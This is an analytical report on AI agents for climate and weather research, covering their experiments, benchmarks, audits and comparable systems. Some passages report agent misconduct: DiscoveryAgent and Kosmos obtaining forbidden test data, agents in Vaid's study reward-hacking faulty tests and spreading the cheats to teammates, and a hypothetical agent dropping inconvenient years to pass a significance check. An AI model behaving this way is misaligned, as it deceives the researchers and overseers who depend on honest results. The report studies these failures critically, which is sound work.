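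A squall line is a long row of thunderstorms. Some of its rain evaporates as it falls and cools the air, which sinks and spreads along the ground as a "cold pool." Its front edge, the gust front, lifts the warm, moist air ahead of it and so feeds new storms.

The agents tested the hypothesis that unusually dry soil ahead of a squall line strengthens the gust front, making the line move faster and last longer. They ran WRF once with normal soil and once with dry soil. The cold pool was 1.52 °C colder than its surroundings in the normal run but only 1.21 °C colder in the dry run, or about 20% weaker. The squall line also broke into fragments in the dry run, and the main storms shifted about 280 km south.

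These results count against the hypothesis. A gust front's speed is roughly proportional to the square root of the product of the cold pool's depth and its temperature difference. If the depth stayed the same, the front in the dry run would move at about 89% of its speed in the normal run (√(1.21 / 1.52) ≈ 0.89).

The developers nevertheless describe the hypothesis as strongly validated. They argue that the dry, warm air ahead offered less resistance, so the gust front strengthened even though the cold pool weakened. That is possible, but they give no measured speed for the front and no lifetime for the squall line. Their conclusion describes the confirmed hypothesis as one of "cold pool weakening," although one would expect a stronger gust front to come with a stronger cold pool.

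### A warmer sea and Typhoon In-fa

The other test concerned Typhoon In-fa, which struck eastern China in July 2021. The researchers hypothesized that a sea 2 °C warmer everywhere would push the typhoon well to the north. The agents raised the sea temperature by 2 °C in one of two 72-hour simulations and held it fixed while the model ran.

The typhoon became much stronger, with its lowest central pressure falling from 944.2 to 924.7 hectopascals. After landfall its track ran slightly south of the original one, so the agents rejected the hypothesis. The output justified this, and it is encouraging that they did not defend the idea they had been given.

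Their explanation is weaker. The largest southward shift was 0.34° of latitude, or about 38 km, but elsewhere the paper gives it as about 280 km. The squall line also shifted 280 km, so somebody may have copied that number by mistake. The explanation also relies partly on patches of cold water around the typhoon. The experiment warmed the whole sea equally, so any cold patches would have been in both runs and can't explain the difference between them.

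Holding the sea temperature fixed probably exaggerated the strengthening as well. A real typhoon stirs up cooler water from below, which weakens it, and a stronger typhoon stirs up more.

TianJi finished the squall line experiment in about 55 minutes and the typhoon experiment in about 130, whereas a student new to WRF can easily spend days getting a first simulation to run. TianJi fixed three errors in each experiment without help, such as a missing table of variables or the wrong number of vertical levels. The team calls the work "expert-level" but reports no comparison with experts on the same tasks, for either speed or quality.

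### How many runs are enough?

Both experiments compared one normal run with one changed run. This is risky for a typhoon because even tiny changes in the starting conditions can significantly alter its path, as the atmospheric scientist Duan Wansuo explained in *Chinese researchers develop AI-driven system to improve typhoon track forecasts* (Du, 2026). Two simulations can therefore end far apart even if the factor under study has no effect. Researchers deal with this by running an ensemble of simulations for each case, with every member starting from a slightly different state.

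Suppose an agent runs ten simulations with a normal sea and ten with a warm one. The average final positions are 120 km apart, measured north to south, and the members of each set vary by 80 km (the standard deviation). The standard error, which is the typical chance error in the difference between the averages, is

√(80² / 10 + 80² / 10) ≈ 36 km

The shift is about 3.4 standard errors. If the warm sea had no effect, a shift this large would turn up in roughly one comparison in 300. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45 to 195 km, so the direction is fairly certain but the exact distance is not.

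With only one run of each kind, the standard error would be √(80² + 80²), or about 113 km. A shift of 120 km could easily occur by chance, and a shift of at least 38 km would occur by chance about three times in four. If In-fa's simulated track varied as much as in this example, TianJi's two runs could not show that the warm sea moved the typhoon. The drop in pressure is more believable, because typhoons get their energy from warm water.

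A 38 km shift would reach two standard errors with about 36 runs in each set. Even if every pair took the full 130 minutes of TianJi's session, 36 pairs would take 78 hours, or just over three days. An agent could set up all of these runs with almost no extra human work, so saving labor is little reason to stop at two. Starting each normal run and its warm counterpart from the same state can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the random variation then cancels.

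### Experiments with air pollution

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on TianJi, adapted the approach to air chemistry in *TianJi-Environ*. Their agents operate WRF-Chem, a version of WRF that also simulates emissions, chemical reactions and airborne particles. Before each experiment, the system records which results would weaken or refute the hypothesis. This makes it harder for researchers to declare success afterward, as TianJi's developers did with the squall line.

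Their ozone experiment tested whether one factor changes the effect of another, which takes four runs instead of two. Nitrogen oxides from traffic and industry help to form ozone in sunlight. Airborne particles dim the sunlight, so they might change how much a cut in these emissions lowers ozone. The agents simulated three days in June 2021 over the North China Plain, with and without a 30% cut in nitrogen oxides, and with and without the particles' effect on sunlight. The table gives the change from the control run in the day's highest eight-hour average ozone, in parts per billion.

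| | Without the particle effect | With the particle effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal emissions | 0 (control) | −0.021 |
| 30% less nitrogen oxides | −0.058 | about −0.021 |

The cut lowered ozone by 0.058 without the particle effect and by almost nothing with it. The direction of the difference is interesting, but its size is negligible next to typical ozone levels of tens of parts per billion. Larger local changes can also cancel out in an average, since cutting nitrogen oxides can raise ozone in a city while lowering it in the countryside.

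As expected, the particles reduced sunlight at the ground by 2.26% and the depth of the well-mixed air near the surface by 1.25%. The output lacked the rate at which sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide, a key step between sunlight and ozone. The system therefore rated the hypothesis as only partially supported, which seems right.

Its second experiment tested whether soot helped trap pollution over the Guanzhong Basin, around Xi'an, in December 2014. Soot absorbs sunlight and can warm the air above a city while the ground stays cool. The warm air then acts as a lid and traps pollution below. The agents ran four simulations that combined normal or high soot with the particle effect on or off. The experiment failed because the extra soot hardly showed up in the simulated air, so the high-soot runs were almost identical to the normal ones.

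All 76 recorded tool calls in this case succeeded, so a software log would have shown no failures. The system found the problem because it checks whether the intended change appears in the output before it looks at the pollution. Without that check, an agent could easily have reported that soot makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the system has little ability to redesign a failed experiment automatically, and that its standard workflow does not yet compare results with observations.

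### Diagnosing extreme weather from data

A forecaster who has to explain a developing rainstorm usually has no time for dozens of simulations. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HVR-Met*, present a system for this kind of work. Several of the researchers work at the CMA, but the launch reports on ZHU·GE do not mention it. The letters HVR stand for hypothesis, verification and replanning, and the system works in this order:

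1. It classifies the event as a rainstorm, snowstorm, gale, heat wave or cold wave.
2. It picks five maps or calculated quantities that should look abnormal in such an event. For a rainstorm, one might be the amount of water vapor flowing into the region.
3. It calculates and plots them from reanalysis data. A map counts as abnormal if it shows a clear feature such as a vortex or a cold front, and a number counts if it is far from its 20-year average.
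4. It replaces any that look normal and tries again, until it has five abnormal ones or reaches 50 turns.

The choices in the second step come from a library. The team extracted it from 584 papers, and five senior forecasters checked it. When the library was removed, the average score of the final reports fell from 3.94 out of 5 to 0.40, so most of the system's skill at choosing evidence seems to come from the forecasters' literature.

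The team tested HVR-Met on 100 events that happened after its language models' training data ended. A language model scored the reports, and its scores agreed fairly well with those that experts gave for 30 of the events. Tang and colleagues report that 85% of reports passed, meaning they scored above 4. If the scores are whole numbers, that would require an average of at least 4.25, so a score of 4 probably also counted as a pass. GPT-5 gave the best results, but only 31% of its answers to the hardest calculations were within 5% of the correct value. That figure is probably out of date.

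HVR-Met's main limitation is that it runs no experiments, and newer models would not change that. It finds abnormal conditions that accompany a storm, but some of them may be effects of the storm. Rising air produces rain, for example, but the condensing water also releases heat that makes the air rise faster. HVR-Met also replaces evidence that looks normal, which makes it easier to assemble a convincing story. It would be useful for choosing which causes to test in a simulation. If it pointed to moisture from the South China Sea, a researcher could reduce that moisture in WRF and see whether the storm still formed.

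### Results that depend on the model

A sensitivity experiment identifies a cause within the model. This finding applies to the real atmosphere only if the model represents the relevant processes well enough, and a good match with observations does not guarantee that it does.

In *SciExam for ENSO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had twelve agent systems each build a small model of El Niño from observations, and six of the models scored higher than a published model. Scientists have two explanations for why warm events in the eastern Pacific tend to be stronger than cold ones. The ocean and atmosphere may respond unequally to warming and cooling, or random disturbances, such as bursts of wind, may be stronger when the water is warm.

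The researchers then removed parts of the agents' models to find out which ones mattered. Claude Fable 5.1's model needed only the changing disturbances, while GPT-6 Astra's needed the unequal response. Both had beaten the published model. Making the disturbances equally strong at all times would remove the difference between warm and cold events in the first model but not in the second. A researcher with only one of these models would get a clear result and not know that the other gives a different one. Repeating an experiment in a second, independently built model is therefore more useful than many extra runs in the first.

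Changing one process can also disturb others. To test how much cold pools matter, a researcher could stop rain from evaporating in the model. The cold pool would disappear, but more rain would reach the ground and the air below the clouds would be drier. Any change in the storm could come from these side effects. Changing a process by several smaller amounts is safer than switching it off, because the researcher can check whether the response grows steadily.

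Pantiukhin and colleagues used another good safeguard by comparing each edit their agents made to AI models with random changes of the same size. In one case, halving certain weights that control high-altitude winds kept a model stable for a year, while with each of three random changes to the same weights, it became unstable within 110 days. The agents also wrote down 41 predictions before another set of year-long runs. Only 12 came true, and the written list made the others harder to overlook.

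### Known mechanisms and new ones

Cold pools and the effect of warm seas on typhoons are textbook subjects. An agent that tests them can draw on papers that describe the expected result, the best settings and the quantities to plot. There are no such papers for a new mechanism, and an unexpected result could be a discovery, an error in the setup or an artifact of the model.

In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) asked ten language models to invent formulas for how cloud droplets merge into raindrops, and checked them against detailed simulations. With four rounds of automatic feedback, 19 of 100 formulas were more accurate than the best published one. But when Lamb adjusted the constants in the published formula to fit the same simulations, only two were still more accurate. Both came from Claude Opus 5.5, and the better one kept part of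 the published formula's structure. Lamb considers it unclear whether agents can improve the physics or mainly recombine existing ideas. A formula that works well alone may do worse inside a full weather model, where small errors can grow.

The launch report by 高 doesn't specify whether ZHU·GE's experiments include simulations. If they do, the platform could test causes as TianJi does, and the CMA has the computers to run proper ensembles. Without simulations, the platform can only propose mechanisms, as EarthLink does.

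## How far can the conclusions of such an agent be trusted?

ZHU·GE's developers have published no test results, so the evidence has to come from tests of other agents. Those agents usually complete most steps of a study but rarely all of them, and they often skip the steps that would expose a false conclusion.

### The 3% test

When Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented Duanyan in July 2026, he said AI's success rate in coding had risen from under 5% to more than 88% in 18 months, 央广网 reported. But he said the best models had stayed at about 3% on an Allen Institute test of end-to-end research.

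The test is probably E2E-Bench-Hard, part of a collection published by the Allen Institute for AI in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). E2E-Bench-Hard has 40 test tasks, all in computer science and none about weather. Each task gives an agent a hypothesis and lists what to vary, compare and measure. The agent designs the experiment, writes and runs the code, and submits a report, the code and the result files.

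*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 40 tasks, each scored on 8 to 17 yes/no criteria, such as whether the agent ran the experiment several times. A language model judges the work by reading the report, code and files together, and it should reject any claim in the report that the code and files do not support. The score for a task is the share of criteria met, and the overall score is the average across all tasks.

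Zhou's 3% instead measures the share of tasks in which an agent met every criterion. It probably represents one task out of 40, or 2.5%. Bragg and colleagues show why the figure is so low. An agent that succeeds at each step of a ten-step study 70% of the time completes the whole study in 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of cases. The agents that Zhou described as stuck at 3% were therefore doing about two thirds of the work.

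The table compares the original scores with those on the official leaderboard of 4 September 2026. ReAct is a simple loop in which a model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result.

| Agent | Score in 2025 | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine | – | 81.6% |
| ReAct with Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 65.5% |
| Asta Panda | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Asta CodeScientist | 64.5% | 55.8% |
| ReAct with GPT-5 | 42.1% | 38.2% |
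| Faker | 25.4% | – |

Qiushi Engine, which Li and colleagues developed at Zhejiang University, met every criterion in four of the 40 tasks (10%), so Zhou's figure is out of date. It met 82% of all the criteria, and a task has 12.7 on average. If it met each criterion independently at that rate, it would complete 0.82^12.7, or about 8%, of tasks. A modest gain in reliability, to 95% per criterion, would raise that to about half.

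The three older agents' scores fell by 4 to 12 points, but the listed costs of their runs did not change, so the institute probably scored the same work again with a different judge. If so, the choice of judge alone can change a score by 12 points.

Faker, a program that invents results without doing any research, still met a quarter of the criteria under the original scoring. A high score also doesn't mean that the agent discovered anything useful. One of Qiushi's four perfect scores was for a study of a method for recognizing emotions in dialogue. The method's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.000 to 0.066 depending on the random numbers it started with, so it hardly worked. Qiushi reported this honestly and deserved its marks, which were for completeness.

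The criteria that Qiushi missed are more worrying for climate research than its average score. In 16 of the 40 tasks, it fell short on repeated runs or statistical tests. In eight, it fell short on studies that remove or vary part of a method to see whether it matters. Li and colleagues think agents leave this work until last and then run out of steps. A climate agent with the same weakness would run one pair of simulations and report the difference as an effect, as TianJi did with its typhoon.

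Agents have similar trouble when they try to reproduce published research. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. The agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating the output.

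### Tests on Earth science tasks

*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 403 tasks that involve satellite images, gridded weather data, maps and simulations. The agents have 77 tools, and a task takes about 60 steps on average. Depending on the task, the agent has to calculate a quantity from data, simulate the effect of a change, or try to reconstruct a number from a published document.

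The team scored the agent's work in two ways. One score compares its steps with a checked solution and gives credit for the right tools, settings and order. The other depends on whether its answer is within a set tolerance of the correct value. If the correct rainfall is 40 millimeters and the tolerance is 2 millimeters, an answer of 41.5 passes and 44 fails.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the test, scored 59.2 out of 100 for its use of tools, but only 22.9% of its answers were within tolerance. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 21.0%. The models' mistakes were mostly in setting up the tools rather than choosing them. If an agent picks the right rainfall tool but requests the wrong months, the tool returns a normal-looking table of numbers and no error message.

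*ClimateAgent* reports much better results. Its agent completed all 85 tasks in a test covering subjects such as drought, heat waves and tropical cyclones. The agent's reports scored 8.32 for quality, compared with 6.27 for GitHub Copilot and 3.26 for a system based on GPT-5. But the same team designed the agent and the test, just as EarthLink's team designed its own expert ratings. A well-written report can also contain a wrong number, so TerraBench's numerical tolerance is the more useful check.

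Improving a numerical model requires other skills. *ESM-bench, Testing Whether AI Agents Understand Earth System Model Physics* (2026) presents 243 tasks based on the physics and code of these models, with a check for answers that an AI model may have memorized. It reports that by April 2026, agents could partly identify the physical problem behind some bugs but mostly failed at changing parameterizations, the formulas for processes too small for the model's grid. Such changes are a large part of improving existing models, which ZHU·GE's developers list among its uses.

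Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which built the El Niño models described above, came out after these tests and would probably score higher on all of them.

### Patterns that arise by chance

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still report a link that doesn't exist. Suppose it looks for predictors of summer rain along the Yangtze among 200 quantities, such as sea temperatures in different places, and none of them has any real connection with the rain. At the usual 5% significance level, each has a 5% chance of appearing to be connected. On average the agent will get

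200 × 0.05 = 10

false findings. Neighboring patches of ocean warm and cool together, so the false findings will often lie side by side. On a map they would look like a physical pattern, which is more convincing than ten scattered dots.

If the list also contains five real predictors and the agent detects four of them, it will report 14 links, 10 of which are false.

The standard remedies make real links harder to detect. The agent can divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which makes a false finding unlikely. With 40 years of data, however, a correlation would then have to reach about 0.55 instead of 0.31, and many real links are weaker than that. Alternatively, the agent can search one half of the record and test what it finds on the other half. Only about one false finding in 20 would pass the second test, but each half has just 20 years of data, so the correlation threshold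 rises to 0.44.

Climate records also contain less information than their length suggests. The ocean changes slowly, so a warm year often follows another warm year and adds little that is new. Researchers measure this persistence by the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each year's value and the value of the year before. For two series of n years with autocorrelations r₁ and r₂, the number of independent values is roughly

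n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

With 40 years of data and an autocorrelation of 0.5 in both series, the effective sample size is 40 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 24. This raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.31 to 0.40. An agent that overlooked the autocorrelation would report a correlation of 0.35 as significant when it is not.

The two problems add up. Using the threshold of 0.31 on such series raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 14%, so the 200 unrelated predictors would produce about 28 false findings instead of 10. No correction is needed if either series has no persistence, because r₁r₂ is then zero. The correction therefore matters more when comparing two ocean temperatures than when comparing an ocean temperature with summer rain, which usually depends little on rain the previous summer.

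Both corrections take only a few lines of code. A platform like ZHU·GE could build them into its tools and apply them every time, which many human researchers fail to do.

### More ideas or more noise?

Scientists disagree about whether generating hypotheses quickly by machine helps research. In Xinhua's report from an August 2026 conference in Beijing, Li Linjing of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that AI draws on more knowledge than a human scientist, so it can broaden researchers' view, turn up more new phenomena and suggest more directions to explore. The computer scientist Li Guojie replies that AI produces masses of plausible-looking hypotheses, most of which nobody can verify, and that scientists waste resources on low-priority ones.

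A case that 张 describes gives some support to both. Dewpoint Therapeutics was exploring ways to dissolve certain clusters of molecules in cells. Google's co-scientist suggested sticking the clusters together instead, so that they might block the reading of the gene MYC. The laboratory's researchers had never considered this idea and found it attractive. 张 reports no experiment that tested it.

Li Guojie's objection is more serious when proposals take longer to test. A forecaster can check a proposed correction for the Sichuan Basin against old forecasts in minutes, so a hundred bad proposals do little harm. Testing a mechanism may take 36 pairs of simulations, or 78 hours at TianJi's speed. An agent could propose a hundred mechanisms in an afternoon, but one computer running at that speed could test only about two a week, so someone would have to choose which ones to test.

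In 焦's discussion, the geologist Shen Shuzhong wants people to review every key result in serious research, with independent verification where necessary. If a result contradicts the geological record, Shen would check the original data and the model's assumptions before accepting it.

The chemist Liu Zhongmin points out that published papers mostly describe successes, while failures are known only to the researchers who had them. An AI system that learns only from good results may therefore be badly misled. ZHU·GE's 2 million literature records presumably have the same bias. If ten teams looked for an influence of the Indian Ocean on the Yangtze and only the two that found it published their results, an agent would read two papers in favor and none against.

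### What physical theory adds

At the October 2026 forum, the mathematician Guo Lei said that algorithms can find correlations and even help design experiments, but establishing a cause usually also takes theory, a method for separating causes from coincidences, and several kinds of evidence. According to 孙, the geochemist Zheng Yongfei said that even the most complex model and the most powerful computer can give a misleading answer if scientists misjudge the nature of a problem.

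Theory also reduces false findings by narrowing the set of predictors to test. Suppose physical reasoning suggests that only five of the 200 predictors could plausibly affect rain along the Yangtze. Testing just those five would give 5 × 0.05, or 0.25, false findings on average instead of 10.

It also provides checks that don't depend on statistics. An extra millimeter of rain a day over a million square kilometers is a billion tonnes of water a day. If an agent claims that a warm ocean caused this rain, it should be able to show that the winds carried in more water vapor or that more water evaporated within the region, which it often couldn't do if the link were a coincidence.

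In *Foundation models in Earth system science*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) list physical inconsistency and poor scientific validation among the main weaknesses of large AI models in this field. They propose building physical laws into the models and adding causal reasoning methods. Neither requires new models, since an agent can already run a water budget as one of its tools.

The drawback is that relying on theory can rule out a real discovery. A search limited to five accepted predictors would miss an unknown influence from the Atlantic, which is the kind of surprise Li Linjing hopes for. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent search widely but treat its findings as candidates, each of which would need a physical explanation and a test on new data.

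### The column that Kosmos overlooked

Knowledge of the data can matter as much as theory. According to 张, a molecular geneticist at Stanford University gave an AI system called Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the scientist corrected Kosmos, the analysis revealed a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

The case shows a benefit as well as a risk, because the scientist, working alone, might never have found the feature in 30 million rows. But the correction came from someone who knew what the column meant. Weather records have similar columns, which mark doubtful readings or the dates when a station moved. An agent that skipped these columns could mistake a station's move for a change in the climate.

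### Can audit agents find the mistakes?

Duanyan records every step of its work, and ZHU·GE may do the same, but a record is useful only if someone can find the mistakes in it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can help find them. In their system, a scientist chooses or rewrites the hypothesis before each round of research, and the system saves every question, program and result. Separate audit agents, which take no part in the research, read the saved records, answer the scientist's questions and can rerun an analysis.

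The team had DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent classify variable stars. It took 50 claims from each system's results and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor with access to the system's records then had to find the altered claims. The team repeated this with five different selections.

It scored the auditors by F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms:

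F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The best auditor of DiscoveryAgent's records scored 0.965 at finding the 25 altered claims among 50. For comparison, an auditor that found 24 of them and wrongly flagged one good claim would score 48/50, or 0.96. With only the report, the same AI model scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was nearly useless for finding these errors.

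The way a system organizes its records also affects whether auditors catch errors. One altered claim about Kosmos's work gave the share of stars with a certain type of measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary pointed to another file for the true figure. For the coding agent, the team had removed a warning that the agent chose and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

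In a second experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors that the team had planted in a paper about proteins. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the full records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

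Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times more valid errors. The difference is large, but the exact ratio means little because the group without the audit agent found only one planted error. If it had found two, the ratio would have been seven. The other group had both the records and the audit agent, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The planted errors were differences between what the paper claimed and what the system had done. An audit agent should be good at catching these, and it would probably have caught EarthLink's wrong coefficients for MIROC6. It may be much worse at catching a faulty method that the report describes accurately. If a research agent failed to weight temperatures by area, its code, records and report would be consistent with each other, but its climate sensitivity would be wrong. Queen and colleagues likewise caution that their scores do not measure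 scientific correctness.

An audit also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the data reserved for its final test during the protein research, although its instructions forbade this. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The researchers returned to the state saved before that round, blocked the web addresses and ran the later rounds again. They also excluded Kosmos from the same comparison because it had fetched the answers from the internet. An agent for weather research could obtain its test answers by accident, since past weather data is available from many public sources.

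### When agents check one another

Cross-checking by several agents, another of Duanyan's safeguards, assumes that a good agent will correct a bad one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that a bad agent can instead corrupt a good one. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial AI models. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

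In the main experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them there still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission and that the record also supplies a working method.

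Warnings reduced cheating if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and two did after a second warning. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Cheating also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

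The choice of model made a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But climate research also has checks that an agent could game. Suppose a platform accepts any correlation that reaches 0.40, the threshold for statistical significance. An agent finds a correlation of 0.38, drops two years that weaken it, and gets 0.41. If the platform stores this as an approved analysis for reuse, as EarthLink does with plans and scripts, other agents may also learn to drop years that weaken their results.

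Vaid's findings also complicate the case for shared records. Auditors and scientists need to see every failed attempt, including the cheats, but showing the cheats to working agents can spread them. DiscoveryAgent's audit agents stay outside the research, which makes it easier to show them the cheats without exposing the working agents. A platform could give its auditors the full record and its working agents a version without the rejected shortcuts.

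An independent check should also start from the question and the original data, without the first agent's code or answer. If the second agent uses a different language model and gets the same correlation between the Indian Ocean and the Yangtze, a coding error becomes much less likely. The agreement does not help rule out a coincidence in the data, because both agents analyzed the same summers.

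## What comparable research systems exist in China and elsewhere?

Apart from TianJi and EarthLink, Zephyrus, which answers questions about weather data, is probably the agent closest to ZHU·GE in subject. Other instructive systems come from China's earthquake agency, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Google, the nonprofit FutureHouse and NASA.

### Zephyrus and weather data

Researchers at the University of California San Diego built Zephyrus to make weather data easier for students and young scientists to use, according to UC San Diego's *New AI Agent Could Transform How Scientists Study Weather and Climate*. A user might ask which country had the strongest wind on a certain day, and the agent writes a short program to find out. Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Zephyrus*, describe its five tools:

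- ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, with a grid spacing of 1.5°
- a geolocator, which finds the grid cells that belong to a named place
- an AI forecasting model called Stormer
- a simplified numerical model of the atmosphere
- a store of climate averages and extremes for 1979 to 2000

The numerical model simulates five days in about 25 seconds on one graphics processor. An agent could use it to run 36 pairs of simulations in half an hour, which would take three days at TianJi's speed. But its grid spacing is about 3.5°, or 390 km, so a typhoon would fit inside one or two cells. The model is better suited to questions about large-scale winds.

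The team tested Zephyrus on 2,230 questions of 49 types. For most types, they filled in a template with a random place, date and quantity, then calculated the answer from ERA5 with a program that a person had written or checked. A language model can't easily answer such questions from memory. GPT-5-Mini got 17% of them right without the data and 61% with the tools.

Zephyrus's scores fell sharply as the questions got harder. Depending on the language model and the version of the agent, it correctly answered 76–91% of the easy questions, 49–64% of the medium ones and 14–38% of the hard ones. An easy question may need a single lookup, while a hard one may ask where extreme weather struck. The team took the reference answers to the extreme-weather questions from a disaster database. Such a database may omit a violent storm over empty land, and a deadly flood in one valley may look unremarkable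 in grid cells about 170 km wide. Some wrong answers may therefore be due to the data rather than the agent's reasoning.

Zephyrus also wrote poor weather reports. The team compared the claims in each report with those in a professional one and calculated F1, as Queen and colleagues did for their auditors. Here F1 combines precision, which is roughly the share of the agent's checkable claims that the professional report supports, and recall, which is the share of the professional's claims that the agent covers. It is low if either is low. The best average score was 0.27. An accurate report that left out most of the professional's claims, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.16, would get that score. Every version failed completely at global outlooks for the next three months, which are closer to the Yangtze question than a lookup is. The best language model tested was GPT-5.2, so newer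 models would probably do better.

One version of Zephyrus writes a complete program and revises it only if it crashes. Another checks each result before choosing its next step, as ZHU·GE is meant to do. With OpenAI's models, the step-by-step version scored only 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points higher, and with two other models it scored lower. Many of the questions need only one calculation, which probably left little to revise. A real study would better test the ability to adapt to results.

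### China's earthquake science agent

The China Earthquake Administration's agent has a narrower purpose than ZHU·GE. People's Daily's *地震科研有了“智能助手”* (2026) describes a conversational system with more than 80 data-processing interfaces. Its seven main tasks are looking up past earthquakes, compiling statistics, drawing graphs, drawing maps, identifying waveforms, analyzing data and writing reports. If a seismologist asks for a set of emergency maps, the agent fetches records from official catalogs, does the calculations and draws a map in about ten seconds.

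People's Daily gives the system's accuracy as 98.5% but does not explain what counted as correct or how many requests the testers made. Many of these tasks, such as converting one measure of an earthquake's size into another, have a known right answer. The figure therefore can't be compared with scores for designing and completing a study.

The agent combines a language model with Diting, an AI model that processes raw signals from seismic stations. Diting has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than 26 million recordings. This design would also suit weather research, where a model trained on radar images could interpret them for the language model.

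More than 500 specialists at over 140 organizations applied to try the agent. They mainly wanted it to draw maps and charts, find data quickly, and help with analysis and reports. ZHU·GE's first users may likewise value it more for routine work than for autonomous discovery.

### Panshi, a system for many sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) calls its system Panshi in Chinese and ScienceOne in English. In 2025 it connected 90 petabytes of data, 170 million papers and more than 300 calculation tools, according to *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (科技导报, 2025). That is about eight times as much data as ZHU·GE had at launch and 85 times as many papers as it had literature records, although Panshi serves many sciences.

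In April 2026 CAS released ScienceOne 100, which adds eight specialized models to the general one, in fields such as geosciences, environmental science and biology. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Unveils AI Model System for Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the system has more than 2,000 research tools and is used at over 50 CAS institutes. The general model can carry out more than 150 steps in a row, according to 李 in *中国科学院发布“磐石100”模型体系*.

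Version 2.0 of the general model followed in July. Its developers had prepared 8 million examples of scientific reasoning for training, up from 6.5 million in April. The model can also run simulations on supercomputers in fields such as quantum chemistry, according to Xinhua's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026). Neither announcement gives new totals for data and papers.

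CAS reports results in several fields. A Panshi agent for particle physics has found more than 11 new ways in which particles decay, using data from the Beijing Spectrometer. Another model predicts solar flares, which can disrupt radio and satellites. 李 reports that it caught every flare of the strongest class and had a true skill statistic (TSS) of 0.95, where

TSS = hits / (hits + misses) − false alarms / (false alarms + correct all-clears)

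If both figures refer to the same forecasts, the model predicted 100% of the flares but gave a false alarm on 5% of the quiet days. If strong flares occurred on 10 days out of 1,000, the model would predict all ten but also give about 50 false alarms, so five out of six warnings would be wrong. The threat score, which Fengqing's evaluators used for heavy rain, would be 10/60, or 0.17. A satellite operator might accept that many false alarms, but the TSS alone barely reflects them.

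Panshi's most popular function is an assistant for reading scientific papers. CAS puts its accuracy at 90%, compared with about 70% for leading international systems (Li, 2026, *Novel AI model to advance research and redefine innovation landscape*). Even at 90%, a researcher would have to check anything important. Users can also change the task while Panshi is working, a kind of control that ZHU·GE's developers have not described.

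CAS has also tried to make datasets easier for agents to interpret. Its Scientific Data Skill Bank packages a dataset's description, file structure, origin and usage instructions into a "skill" that an agent can load, according to CNIC's *Scientific Data Skill Bank Officially Launched* (2026). Such a skill might have included a description of the column that Kosmos overlooked.

### Google's Co-Scientist

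*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin on 19 May 2026. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both teams present only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, such as that a certain drug will work against a certain disease. Neither paper shows how well its system would do on climate research.

Given a research goal, Co-Scientist's agents propose hypotheses, criticize them, and combine or refine the best ones. They also hold a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and gives them Elo ratings, like those of chess players. In the standard Elo system, if A and B have ratings R_A and R_B,

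chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. Because a language model judges the tournament, a high rating reflects the model's judgments and doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is true.

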